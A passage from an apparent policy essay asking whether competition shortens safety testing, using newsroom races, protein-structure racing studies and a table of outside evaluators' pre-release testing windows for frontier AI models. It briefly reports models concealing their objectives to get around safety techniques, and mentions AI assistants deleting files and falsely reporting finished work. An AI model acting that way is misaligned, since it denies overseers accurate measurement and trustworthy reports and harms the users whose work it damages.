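Readers in Pant and Trombetta's model learn the truth as soon as both outlets have published, but AI customers may wait much longer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. If he is right, a fault found after release may not show that the developer was careless, since longer testing might have missed it too. Hidden faults are a bigger problem. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become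 better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

Longer testing can improve a developer's reputation only if customers can see the difference it makes. They would have to learn of faults while they could still switch, and the faults would have to be noticeably more common in models that developers had tested briefly. A failure that makes people distrust every developer equally gives no developer a reason to test more than its rivals.

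The people harmed must also be able to affect the developer's sales. A company will be angry if the coding assistant it buys deletes its files, but it may lose nothing and keep paying if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus says little about the risks to everyone else. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in the same document that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophe. A developer that could never pay for all the harm has less reason to prevent it than the size of the harm would suggest.

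As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty extends to people who are not its customers, but it does not make customers care about them. For competition to lengthen tests for harm to third parties, some of the cost of that harm would have to reach buyers or developers, for example through lawsuits, insurance premiums or customers' refusal to deal with a company that had caused a disaster. Otherwise, rivalry is more likely to lengthen tests for deleted files and false reports of finished work than tests for whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

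## What happens to accuracy when newsrooms race

In theory, a rival can make a news outlet check its stories either less or more, depending on what readers notice and how much a scoop is worth. Newsrooms are a good source of evidence because they race every day and many of their mistakes come out quickly. The ideal study would follow the same outlets through many similar stories, some with a rival close behind and some without, and count the errors in each group. Most researchers have instead measured how fast outlets follow each other, how often they get things wrong, or what people blame for the mistakes.

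### How fast outlets follow each other

For *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017), Cagé, Hervé and Viaud collected everything that France's main news outlets published online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents from newspapers, broadcasters, websites and news agencies. One algorithm grouped articles about the same event, producing 25,000 stories. Another compared each article with everything already published on that event and marked the passages that matched word for word.

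The second outlet published a story online an average of 169 minutes after the first, but in a quarter of cases the gap was less than four minutes. That is enough time to read a rival's article and rewrite the top of it, but hardly enough to find a second source. Many outlets copied without rewriting, and only about a third of the text was original. The fastest followers copied the most, and text from the slowest twentieth was nearly twice as original as text from the fastest twentieth.

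Some of this copying is less careless than it looks, because outlets pay agencies such as Agence France-Presse for reports that they may reprint. Outlets reacted fastest when an agency had the story first. Without the agency material, the average share of copied text falls to 16%. However, only 3.4% of the documents named the competitor they had copied.

Cagé and colleagues did not check whether the stories were true. Copying a correct story does no harm to accuracy, but the danger is that ten outlets may carry a claim that only one of them has checked. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes earlier work by Barbara Baerns on how newspapers handle agency reports. About 90% of the reports were correct, but newspapers repeated the errors in the rest instead of fixing them.

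In the French data, articles that were 50 percentage points more original than others on the same event had about 40% more shares on Facebook and 17% more on Twitter, after controlling for date and outlet. Cagé and colleagues estimate that original material made up between 45% and 61% of what people read, well above its share of the text. They take this as a sign that readers reward outlets for doing their own reporting.

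That may be partly a reward for speed. The algorithm compares each article only with earlier ones, so whoever publishes first counts as original almost by definition. But an earlier draft by Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2016) found that an outlet's share of the day's audience did not vary with the number of stories it broke. Measuring the whole day's audience could hide a gain from a single scoop. Still, if the finding is right, outlets may gain less from publishing first than they think.

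### How often newspapers are wrong, and what people blame

Researchers have measured newspaper errors in much the same way since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley cut 1,000 articles out of three local papers and asked the people cited in them to look for mistakes. They found some in 46% of the articles. In the largest American audit, Scott Maier sent 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to their sources and received 3,287 replies. The sources reported at least one factual error in 48% of the stories, most often a misquotation, an inaccurate headline or a wrong number. Most errors were fairly small, and the average severity was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

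Porlezza and colleagues repeated the audit in Switzerland and Italy. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories and Italian sources in 52%, though only 15% of the Italians replied. The Swiss rated the errors as less serious than the Americans did, so they may have been stricter about small ones.

The 1936 and 2005 figures are similar, which makes it harder to blame newspaper errors on the internet or 24-hour television. Audits that also count complaints about emphasis or missing information do show a rise. In a table that Stray reproduces from Maier's paper, the share of stories with errors is 47% in a study from around 1980, 55% in 1999 and 61% in 2005. But the studies used different newspapers, and sources may have become more willing to complain.

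Maier's audit and the Swiss one also asked sources why the errors had happened. Sources could give more than one reason.

| Reason given by sources | US stories with errors | Swiss stories with errors |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter did not understand the subject | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Deadline pressure | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Too little research | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Confusing events | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| Pressure to beat other outlets | 6.7% | 7.0% |
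| The source gave wrong information | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Sources blamed deadlines about three times as often as scoops. A daily newspaper has to go to press whether or not it has a rival, so deadline pressure is not evidence of a race. The figures are also weak evidence against a race, because the sources were outside the newsroom and could only guess what had happened there, and few of them blamed themselves. The European samples also left out agency reports, and many of their local, business and culture stories probably didn't interest competitors. If only one story in ten involved a race, 7% would be a high figure.

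Sources, reporters and editors also give different explanations for errors. In a 1982 study by William Tillinghast, sources blamed haste, reporters blamed carelessness and editors blamed misunderstandings. In the 1960s, Gary Lawrence and David Grey interviewed sources and reporters about misleading stories. The sources complained of sensationalism and of reporters who never met them, while the reporters blamed time pressure and the way their newsrooms worked. In a 2020 survey of the public that Shahanaghi cites, 53% thought that news breaking too quickly was a major source of errors.

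Journalists can at least describe what they leave out. Pant and Trombetta quote Howard Kurtz of the Washington Post, who said that publishing on the web almost at once had left reporters without time for extra phone calls and reflection. His account plausibly explains how speed weakens verification, but it doesn't show how many of the missing calls would have caught an error, or whether the Post would have been slower without competitors. Newspapers also face few consequences for most mistakes. Those in Maier's audit corrected fewer than 2% of their flawed stories, according to Slate.

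### Election night 2000

Detailed inquiries into particular mistakes show more directly how newsrooms made their decisions. On the night of 7 November 2000, the US television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida, then retracted the announcement. They later announced that George W. Bush had won the state and the presidency, and retracted that too. Bush eventually won, but the result took five weeks to settle.

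All the networks worked from the same figures. In the early 1990s they had set up Voter News Service (VNS) with the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to share the cost of interviewing voters as they left the polls and of collecting the results. Each network's own "decision desk" used the data to call states, meaning it declared a winner before officials had finished counting. The times below come from Shepard's *How They Blew It* (2001) and from testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001).

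| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:49 p.m. | NBC calls Florida for Gore |
| 7:50 to 7:55 p.m. | CBS, Fox, the AP and CNN follow |
| 8:02 p.m. | ABC follows on television |
| 9:54 p.m. | CBS withdraws the call |
| 10:16 p.m. | VNS withdraws it, after every network except NBC |
| 2:15 a.m. | Fox calls Florida, and the presidency, for Bush |
| By 2:20 a.m. | The other networks follow, but the AP does not |
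| 3:11 a.m. | The AP tells editors that only about 6,000 votes separate the candidates |

At 7:50 p.m. the VNS model gave Gore a more than 99.5% chance of winning. Officials had counted only 237,115 votes out of about 6 million, and polls in the west of the state were still open. Three political scientists working for ABC thought it was too soon to call the race. One of them, Christopher Achen, had spent four days studying why VNS had picked the wrong winner in a 1996 Senate race in New Hampshire, and had worked out a rule of thumb to avoid a repeat. He put Gore's chances at about 85%.

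ABC called the state anyway. Shepard reports that its team could not resist the pressure once the other networks had made the call. This is probably the best evidence from that night that rivals caused an error, since the experts had seen the data and advised waiting. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. ABC told the House committee that its radio service had announced the result at 7:55, and that its television network was showing commercials and local programmes until the hour. The desk had therefore held out for a few minutes at most, and in its written account ABC attributes the decision to the data alone.

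The data were bad in three ways. The first precincts to report were unrepresentative, VNS underestimated the number of absentee votes, and its model compared the race with the wrong past election. ABC concluded that it probably would not have made the call if even one of these errors had been avoided. Waiting would have helped, because Gore's lead began to shrink within ten minutes of ABC's announcement.

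The AP did make a sensible check before it called the state for Gore. Its editors expected a close race, distrusted exit polls that gave him a lead of more than six points, and waited for the first real votes. Those votes were misleading but seemed to confirm the lead, so the AP called the state four minutes after NBC.

The second call was based on a simple calculation. At about 2 a.m., VNS showed Bush some 50,000 votes ahead with 180,000 left to count. Gore needed about 115,000 of those, or 64%, to catch up, which looked out of reach. But a computer fault in Volusia County had added about 20,000 votes to Bush's lead, and roughly twice as many votes remained as VNS had estimated. Bush's true lead was about 30,000 with about 360,000 votes left to count, so Gore needed only about 54% of them, and many were in Democratic areas.

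An analyst with no competitors could have made the same mistake from the same figures. Warren Mitofsky, who ran the desk that CBS and CNN shared, later maintained that he would have called the race for Bush whatever the others did. But ABC's president, David Westin, acknowledged to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the pressure was intense for anyone who had seen four competitors name the next president and had not yet done so.

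The networks could have caught the error by checking another count. The AP collected its own results from county offices, and Florida published official returns. In the AP's count, Bush's lead fell from more than 100,000 at 1 a.m. to about 45,000 shortly after 2, and then to less than 16,000 within 15 minutes. The desk serving CBS and CNN did not consult these sources. ABC mistakenly believed that VNS had already included the AP's numbers in its models, and more time would have corrected that mistake only if someone had used it to ask.

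The AP held out, although newspaper editors past their deadlines were phoning to demand a result. Its reporters and editors in Miami and Washington thought Gore still had a slim chance. The AP faced competition too, and it had been wrong earlier that evening, but at 2:15 a.m. it had a second set of numbers and people who knew where the missing votes were.

CNN asked three outsiders, Joan Konner, James Risser and Ben Wattenberg, to investigate its election-night coverage. They described the night as a "collective drag race" and blamed excessive speed, "hyper-competition" and too much faith in experts and polls. They especially criticized the decision to rely on one source and then compete to interpret it fastest. According to Next TV's *CNN fesses up on election "debacle"*, they also doubted that the race made commercial sense, since few viewers keep track of which network calls a state first.

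The committee's chairman, Billy Tauzin, disagreed, and said that one network's ratings had soared in 1994 after it got ahead of VNS. Neither side offered figures at the hearing to settle this. Risser thought a network might lose viewers if it was always far behind, but not if it was a few minutes late. If so, the networks could have waited for another count with almost no loss of viewers, and the belief that minutes mattered did more harm than any real reward for being first did.

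Philip Meyer, a journalism professor, warned in 1991 that shared exit polls would leave nobody to contradict a mistake. In 1988 the networks ran separate polls and the results sometimes differed, which embarrassed the networks but reminded everyone how uncertain the polls were. By 2000 the networks had stopped competing over information, where a rival could expose an error, and were competing mainly over speed. AI developers would run a similar risk if they all relied on the same few tests and raced to finish them.

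### The health care ruling of 2012

On 28 June 2012, the US Supreme Court ruled on President Obama's health care law, particularly its "individual mandate", the requirement that most people have health insurance. The lawyer Tom Goldstein reconstructed the next few minutes in SCOTUSblog's *We're getting wildly differing assessments*. The Court released its opinion at 10:06 a.m., and reporters began reading it while the Chief Justice spoke.

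The opinion first rejected the government's main argument, that Congress could impose the mandate under its power to regulate commerce. It then accepted a second argument, that the mandate was valid as a tax. Anyone who stopped reading after the first part would think the court had struck down the law.

Producers at CNN and Fox News made that mistake. In the Goldstein passage that Longreads (2012) reprinted, CNN's control room asks its producer whether it can go with the story, and after a pause the producer says yes. Fox also asks for confirmation, and its producer replies "100%." Both networks checked by asking the same person again, when a second reader or another minute with the document would have been more useful.

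Bloomberg's team read the same passage and then the next page, which CNN and Fox had missed. Reading that page took only seconds. Bloomberg sent the first alert at 10:07:32, 52 seconds after the Chief Justice had begun to speak, and it was correct.

The false reports confused many people who had prepared for either result. KFF Health News' *Immediately After The Decision* describes the confusion among lawmakers, candidates and even the president. One radio reporter recounts in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he was live on air when CNN and Fox reported one result and other outlets reported another. He had a strong reason to report something, as his competitors already had, but their disagreement was a warning that somebody was wrong, so he stalled. Election-night viewers had no such warning at 2:20 a.m., because every network was reporting the same result.

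It is hard to say how much rivalry contributed to the mistake. CNN and Fox knew that others were reading the same opinion, which is a good reason to suspect that rivalry played a part. But they also had a live audience waiting, and a network with no competitors might still have wanted an answer within a minute. Bloomberg faced the same competition and kept reading. Its methods were not foolproof. Pant and Trombetta note that in September 2008 it falsely reported that United Airlines was filing for bankruptcy, and the airline's share price fell 75% before the correction.

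### Races that did no harm

Some networks have also waited to call elections. In 1980, NBC used exit polls to declare Ronald Reagan president at 8:15 p.m. ABC waited until 9:50, and CBS until 10:20, after Jimmy Carter had conceded. Mitofsky, then in charge of the calls at CBS, told Shepard that waiting had been hard. NBC's early call was correct, but it encouraged the other networks to start using exit polls in the same way.

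In 2004, with new safeguards in place after their mistaken calls in Florida in 2000, the networks held back on calling results. They faced much the same rivals as four years earlier. According to the American Journalism Review, critics praised the coverage as cautious, though one columnist found it dull. The embarrassment of 2000 seems to have been enough to change how the networks raced, but one election isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the new rules or of differences between the two votes.

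Wrong calls were also rare. Andrew Heyward, the president of CBS News, told the House committee that the method had produced six bad calls in more than 2,000 races since the 1960s, or about 0.3%. Most of those races were probably easy to call. A network can hurry with little risk when one candidate is far ahead, but not when the evidence is finely balanced, as it was in Florida. Konner also mentions mistaken calls in New Mexico and Washington State in 2000.

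Other errors had little to do with competition. During the evening in Florida, somebody added a digit to Gore's total in Duval County, turning 4,302 votes into 43,023. The AP believes it would have withdrawn its Gore call sooner without this error. Porlezza and colleagues also cite German research on news agencies' use of press releases, which found that most of the factual errors were already in the releases. An outlet that reprints a release without checking it may be short of staff, or may simply trust the sender.

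### Why the cause is hard to establish

Both cases began with conspicuous mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how often racing leads to error. CNN probably would not have commissioned an inquiry if its calls that night had been correct. Every outlet in the two cases also had rivals, so neither case shows what a network without competition would have done. But the AP and Bloomberg faced competition and avoided the mistake, so rivalry alone was not enough to cause it. The outlets that made the mistake also had weak checks, relying on a single source of data in 2000 and a single reader in 2012.

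The newspaper audits have the opposite problem. They cover ordinary stories and find errors in about half of them, but they do not record whether another outlet was chasing the same story. A researcher could add that information and compare each newspaper's error rates on stories with and without a competitor. Even then, the stories with competitors might be harder to get right, since outlets are more likely to compete over sudden and confusing events.

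A better test would use a change in competition that had nothing to do with the stories. Pant and Trombetta mention work of this kind by Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, who found that the arrival of television in the United States reduced newspapers' readership, advertising and original reporting. This work measured the amount of reporting, not the number of errors. It also suggests a different danger from the one in Florida, because a competitor can weaken checking by taking away the money for reporters, even if nobody is in a hurry. An AI developer with plenty of money would be shorter of time, so the decision desks are the better parallel.

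The cases from those desks are reasonable evidence that pressure from rivals can lead a newsroom to publish when the decision is close. Westin admitted to the pressure, and ABC overrode experts who wanted to wait. It is not known how often this happens, or how many errors it adds to the large number that newspapers make anyway.

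## What happens to quality when scientists race to publish

The Protein Data Bank, the main archive for biologists who work out the shapes of proteins, shows which teams were working on the same protein at the same time, roughly how long each took, and how good the result was. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this archive to test whether competition makes scientists rush. They found that teams work out the structures of the most sought-after proteins sooner but less well, and that competition probably explains much of the difference.

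### How the archive reveals races and quality

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, most teams grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Growing a good crystal can take many attempts. Fitting the model takes hours to weeks, and the scientists decide when it is good enough. At both stages, more work can produce a better structure.

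Journals require scientists to deposit a protein structure in the archive before they publish it. The archive keeps the deposit hidden until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper appears. If two teams deposited structures of the same protein before either was public, they were racing, often without knowing it. The deposits stay on record, so these races can be identified even if the losing team never publishes.

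The archive also scores each structure. Resolution measures how much detail the X-ray data contain. A second score, R-free, measures how well the scientists' model predicts the tenth of the data they set aside. A third counts chemically implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists cannot improve them by exaggerating. Hill and Stein combined the three into one index of quality, which does not measure how important or interesting a protein is.

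Their measure of time is less complete. It runs from the day a team collected its X-ray data to the day it deposited the structure, so it excludes growing the crystal but includes writing the paper.

Nobody recorded how much competition each team expected, so Hill and Stein estimated each protein's "potential", or how attractive it would have looked before anyone knew its shape. They used the protein's type, its gene, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite a paper on its structure. The prediction accounts for only about 18% of the variation in actual citations, but scientists choosing a project also have a limited ability to predict citations.

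### Why the important proteins came out worse

The main analysis covers 16,215 structures from university and company labs, each the first of its protein. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of some 60%. Teams finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Their resolution was worse by roughly a third of an ångström (one ångström is one ten-billionth of a metre). Designing a drug around a protein generally requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35% of the university and company labs' structures fall short of that.

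When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the important ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, which suggests that the gap in quality is not only due to careless scientists preferring famous proteins. The difference in time was no longer statistically significant in this comparison.

A more serious objection is that the structures of important proteins may be harder to work out. Larger proteins usually are harder, but accounting for size reduced the estimated drop in quality by only about a tenth. Size does not capture every difficulty, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists with less reason to race, those in publicly funded "structural genomics" groups. Since the early 2000s, these groups have worked through a wide variety of proteins to make later discoveries easier. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with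 more than four-fifths for other labs. If difficulty fully explained the drop, quality should fall as steeply for important proteins in these groups as it does elsewhere.

| High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones | University and company labs | Structural genomics groups | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 2 months longer | Over 4 months |
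| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

Hill and Stein attribute the last column to competition, which would then account for more than half of the drop in quality. They consider this a low estimate because the genomics groups may also care a little about being first. The estimate could also be too high, because the archive contains only finished structures. If the genomics groups gave up more readily on important proteins that were hard to crystallize, their results would look better than they should.

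The genomics groups also took about a year less than the other labs on average, mainly because they seldom wrote a paper, and their structures were no worse. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of care when two organizations work differently. The same caution applies when comparing how long two AI developers spend on testing.

Structures that had been in a race took about five months less than the others, but their quality was almost the same, which fits the argument less well. Hill and Stein argue that teams respond to the competition they expect, and that races identified afterwards in the archive are a poor measure of this. Some teams hurry because they wrongly believe they have a rival, while others take their time because they don't know one is close.

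To get around this, they used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other organisms because of their medical uses. A human protein is 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and they link that increase to about two months less work and a drop in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. This is a large effect for such a small increase, and it holds only if competition is the sole reason that work on human proteins is of lower quality, so the comparison with the genomics groups is more convincing.

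### What scientists say they would do

In May 2023, Hill and Stein used a survey to assign hypothetical rivals to scientists at random, which is not possible with the archive data. They emailed about 99,000 scientists in ten fields and received 8,237 usable replies. The survey asked each scientist to imagine a project with promising early results. Half were told that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and the other half were told that this was very unlikely.

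Of those who replied, 309 were structural biologists who had used the archive. They expected to spend 17 months on the project without a likely rival and 11 months with one. They also said which of six checks they would do before submitting the paper, such as repeating the main experiment or reviewing the analysis. Their average score for these checks was 3.4% lower with a likely rival. Only two of the six checks, running extra experiments and proofreading, fell by a statistically significant amount.

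The planned time fell by about a third, while the planned checks hardly changed. The scientists may have meant to put other work aside, attempt less, or do the same checks faster, but the survey doesn't show which. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they would skip a check. Scientists in all the other fields also planned to finish sooner if they had a rival, and in most fields they planned somewhat fewer checks.

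*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) describes a laboratory game in which participants gathered data before guessing at a hidden fact. Those competing to be first gathered less data. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan) describes a simulation of a scientific community in which rewards for being first led to studies with smaller samples.

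In theory, competition can also discourage scientists from manipulating their results. Felgenhauer's *Competition for publication-based rewards* models researchers who can either run honest experiments or manipulate their results. More competitors mean a smaller expected reward for each researcher, which can make manipulation no longer worthwhile. But this argument is about cheating, and competition could reduce cheating while still making honest scientists hurry.

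### How much later work repairs

Other teams often determine the structure of an important protein again. Hill and Stein found that the best deposited versions of each structure recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1 years.

These repairs are expensive because the second team usually has to start from a new crystal. In other kinds of research, later scientists can add to hurried work without repeating it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of proteins from more than 700 species. If Sibley had published early, with only half the species, someone else could have added the rest.

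Hill and Stein estimate that repeating a structure costs about $120,000. The total since 1971 is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, depending on which repeats count as improvements. Allowing for uncertainty in the cost per structure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The calculation assumes that none of the repeats would have happened without racing, although scientists would surely have redone some proteins anyway as their equipment improved. On the other hand, it leaves out the harm to anyone who had to wait for a good structure.

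Racing also has a benefit, because a rough protein structure comes out a few months earlier. That may be enough for a biologist who wants a general idea of how the protein works, but a drug designer who needs fine detail may wait years for a structure the first team could have produced with a few more months of work.

### What losing a race costs, and what scientists think it costs

How much scientists should hurry depends on what they lose by coming second. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examines 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, the losing team deposited its structure before the winner's became public. The losers' structures were almost exactly as good as the winners', so differences in how the two papers fared mostly reflect the credit for being first.

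The losing paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations. It still received 44% of the pair's total citations, so the race was far from the winner-take-all contest that many economic models assume. Losing papers whose structures were released within a month of the winner's did as well as the winners, while those about eight months behind received half as many citations. Slower teams may differ in other ways, so the delay may not explain all of that gap.

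Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project, and to estimate how likely they were to be beaten to publication and how much they would lose if that happened. They received 822 replies.

| | What scientists expected | All projects in the archive | Most comparable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
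| Chance of still publishing if beaten | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

A scientist's expected loss from being scooped is roughly the chance of it happening multiplied by the share of citations lost. The scientists' own estimates imply an expected loss of about 16% of their citations, while the figures for comparable projects imply about 1%. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

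Scientists do have some reason to fear being beaten, however. In the five years after losing a race, scientists received 20% fewer citations for their other work, and newcomers received 34% fewer. The archive also does not capture rival papers that overlap with a project without describing nearly the same protein. The actual risk of being beaten is low partly because everyone is already hurrying, and a team that slowed down alone would be beaten more than 3% of the time.

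Hill and Stein found that when teams were beaten earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure, those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams beaten later. They also tended to add more structures and to write more about what the protein does. They could no longer be first, so they had less to gain by hurrying and more to gain by offering something new. The follower in Qi's model of AI releases also takes its time once its rival has released first.

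### How far this applies to AI developers

Hill and Stein's results are better evidence that racing lowers quality than the newsroom cases are, because the results cover thousands of ordinary projects, most of which nobody had picked out because of a mistake. The results also suggest that the pressure is greatest on the most important work. In AI, that would be frontier models, which developers compete hardest to release and whose undetected faults could do the most harm.

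Hill and Stein would expect the same pattern in other fields under three conditions: people agree on which projects are valuable, coming second carries a penalty, and quality comes from steady effort rather than sudden breakthroughs. AI developers clearly meet the first condition and probably meet the second, though the penalty may be smaller than they think. The third holds for much of testing, though even a long test might miss some faults. Judging by the survey, a developer could also shorten its schedule by a third and still run nearly all of its planned tests.

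Structural biologists usually cannot see how far their rivals have got. In Hill and Stein's model, no team can tell that it is ahead, so every team hurries a little. AI developers can try a competitor's latest model on the day it comes out and hear rumours about the next one, although they cannot inspect a model still in training. A developer that knows it is well ahead could test for longer, while one that expects a rival's launch next week might rush more than a scientist who is only vaguely worried about rivals. Racing in AI may therefore do little harm for much of the year but a great deal when a rival's launch seems close.

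AI developers may also overestimate how much they lose when a rival releases first. Scientists make this mistake, and the panel that reviewed CNN's election coverage suspected that television networks do too. Developers have better information than scientists in one respect, because they can watch their own sales after a rival's launch. Reputation may also protect them. When a little-known lab beat a well-known one to publishing on a protein, the well-known lab still received 54% of the citations. A developer with many loyal customers might similarly lose little by releasing a few weeks late, but citations are a weak guide to sales, and a newer company could lose more.

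The repair of protein structures is the least reassuring part of the comparison with AI. A blurred structure does little direct harm before it is replaced, and other scientists can see from its scores that it needs replacing. A released AI model has no comparable score that reveals its hidden faults. A developer can often patch a model far faster than a biologist can grow a new crystal, but the fault may do harm before it is patched.

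## How long AI models are tested before release, and what short tests miss

AI developers keep no shared record of how long models are tested, so the dates have to be found in system cards and evaluators' reports, many of which give none. The available dates suggest that since late 2024, outside evaluators have typically had one to three weeks with a model before its release. That is far less than the months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, but the time evaluators get has not steadily shrunk since then.

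### The record since GPT-4

Most of the dates come from Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Chen compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. In the table, AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a non-profit that tests models for biological dangers.

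| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts hired by OpenAI | Recruiting began 7 months before release | Pre-release versions | Chen, quoting OpenAI |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | February snapshot | Chen, quoting Google |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers | About 2.5 months | Several snapshots | Chen, inferred from OpenAI's dates |
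| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Pre-release version | Chen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier snapshot | Chen, quoting OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Pre-release version | Chen, quoting METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Pre-release versions | Chen, quoting OpenAI and METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Snapshots from 10 July | Chen, quoting METR |
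| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Under 1 week | Early snapshot | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Snapshots from 4 November | Chen, quoting METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Pre-release version | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Pre-release version | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
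| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two snapshots | Chen, quoting OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Pre-release version | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days | Several versions, updated on 6 November | SecureBio |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, but it got access on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so the testing window was four weeks. For GPT-4o, Chen could only count the time from the start of the whole testing programme to the launch, and individual testers may have had much less time. Google's outside testers used a snapshot of Gemini 1.5 Pro from the month of its launch, so they may have done some of their testing after the launch.

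Chen's list has no entry for Meta or xAI. It includes only models whose testing time was published, and it may make testing periods look longer than they typically are, since a developer that gave evaluators two days has little reason to disclose it. The list also omits most testing by developers' own staff.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The belief that testing has become shorter comes largely from a Financial Times report about OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testing of GPT-4 took six months, but testers had only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People involved said the testing was less thorough than before and short of resources. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM quotes a tester who called the change "reckless" and said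 the company should have been growing more cautious.

The sources also complained about the kind of testing. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning models (training them further on specialised material) to see how dangerous they could become. Such tests need custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task, but gave no such result for any newer model. A former technical employee also objected that evaluators were testing snapshots of models that OpenAI then kept developing.

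OpenAI replied that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that no law required developers to tell the public what their models could do.

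The contrast between six months and a few days is probably too stark. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, but Chen found no statement of how long any of them had the model. The six months seem to be the length of the whole effort, while the few days are how long individual testers had. METR had o3 for at least 15 days before its release that same month, though other testers may well have had less than a week, as the newspaper reported. The complaint about fine-tuning is arguably more serious, because a longer schedule would not have helped if nobody ran the tests.

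### Whether windows have shrunk

It is fairer to compare the time a single evaluator had for different releases. METR had six days for o1-preview in 2024 and seven for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, then two to three weeks for each of the next three OpenAI releases in the table. Its time with Anthropic's models rose from about a week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to two weeks for Mythos 5.1. SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models more than doubled between April and November 2026. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had one week for each of those two models.

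METR and SecureBio got more time to test models while competition among developers was intense, which suggests that racing does not always shorten outside testing. Competition may still have kept their testing periods shorter than they would otherwise have been, and a handful of evaluators is a small sample. A dangerous capability can also delay a release. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of its hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026).

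A short testing period matters less if a model differs little from the last one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.1, and found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in its tests of chemical and biological danger. In August, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 with the same safeguards. Evaluators of such models can reuse their tests and look for changes. Releases this close together also make long testing periods harder to schedule. A 20-business-day test of Opus 5.5 would have had to start before Fable 5.1 was out, and an outside group with a small staff might have been testing both at once.

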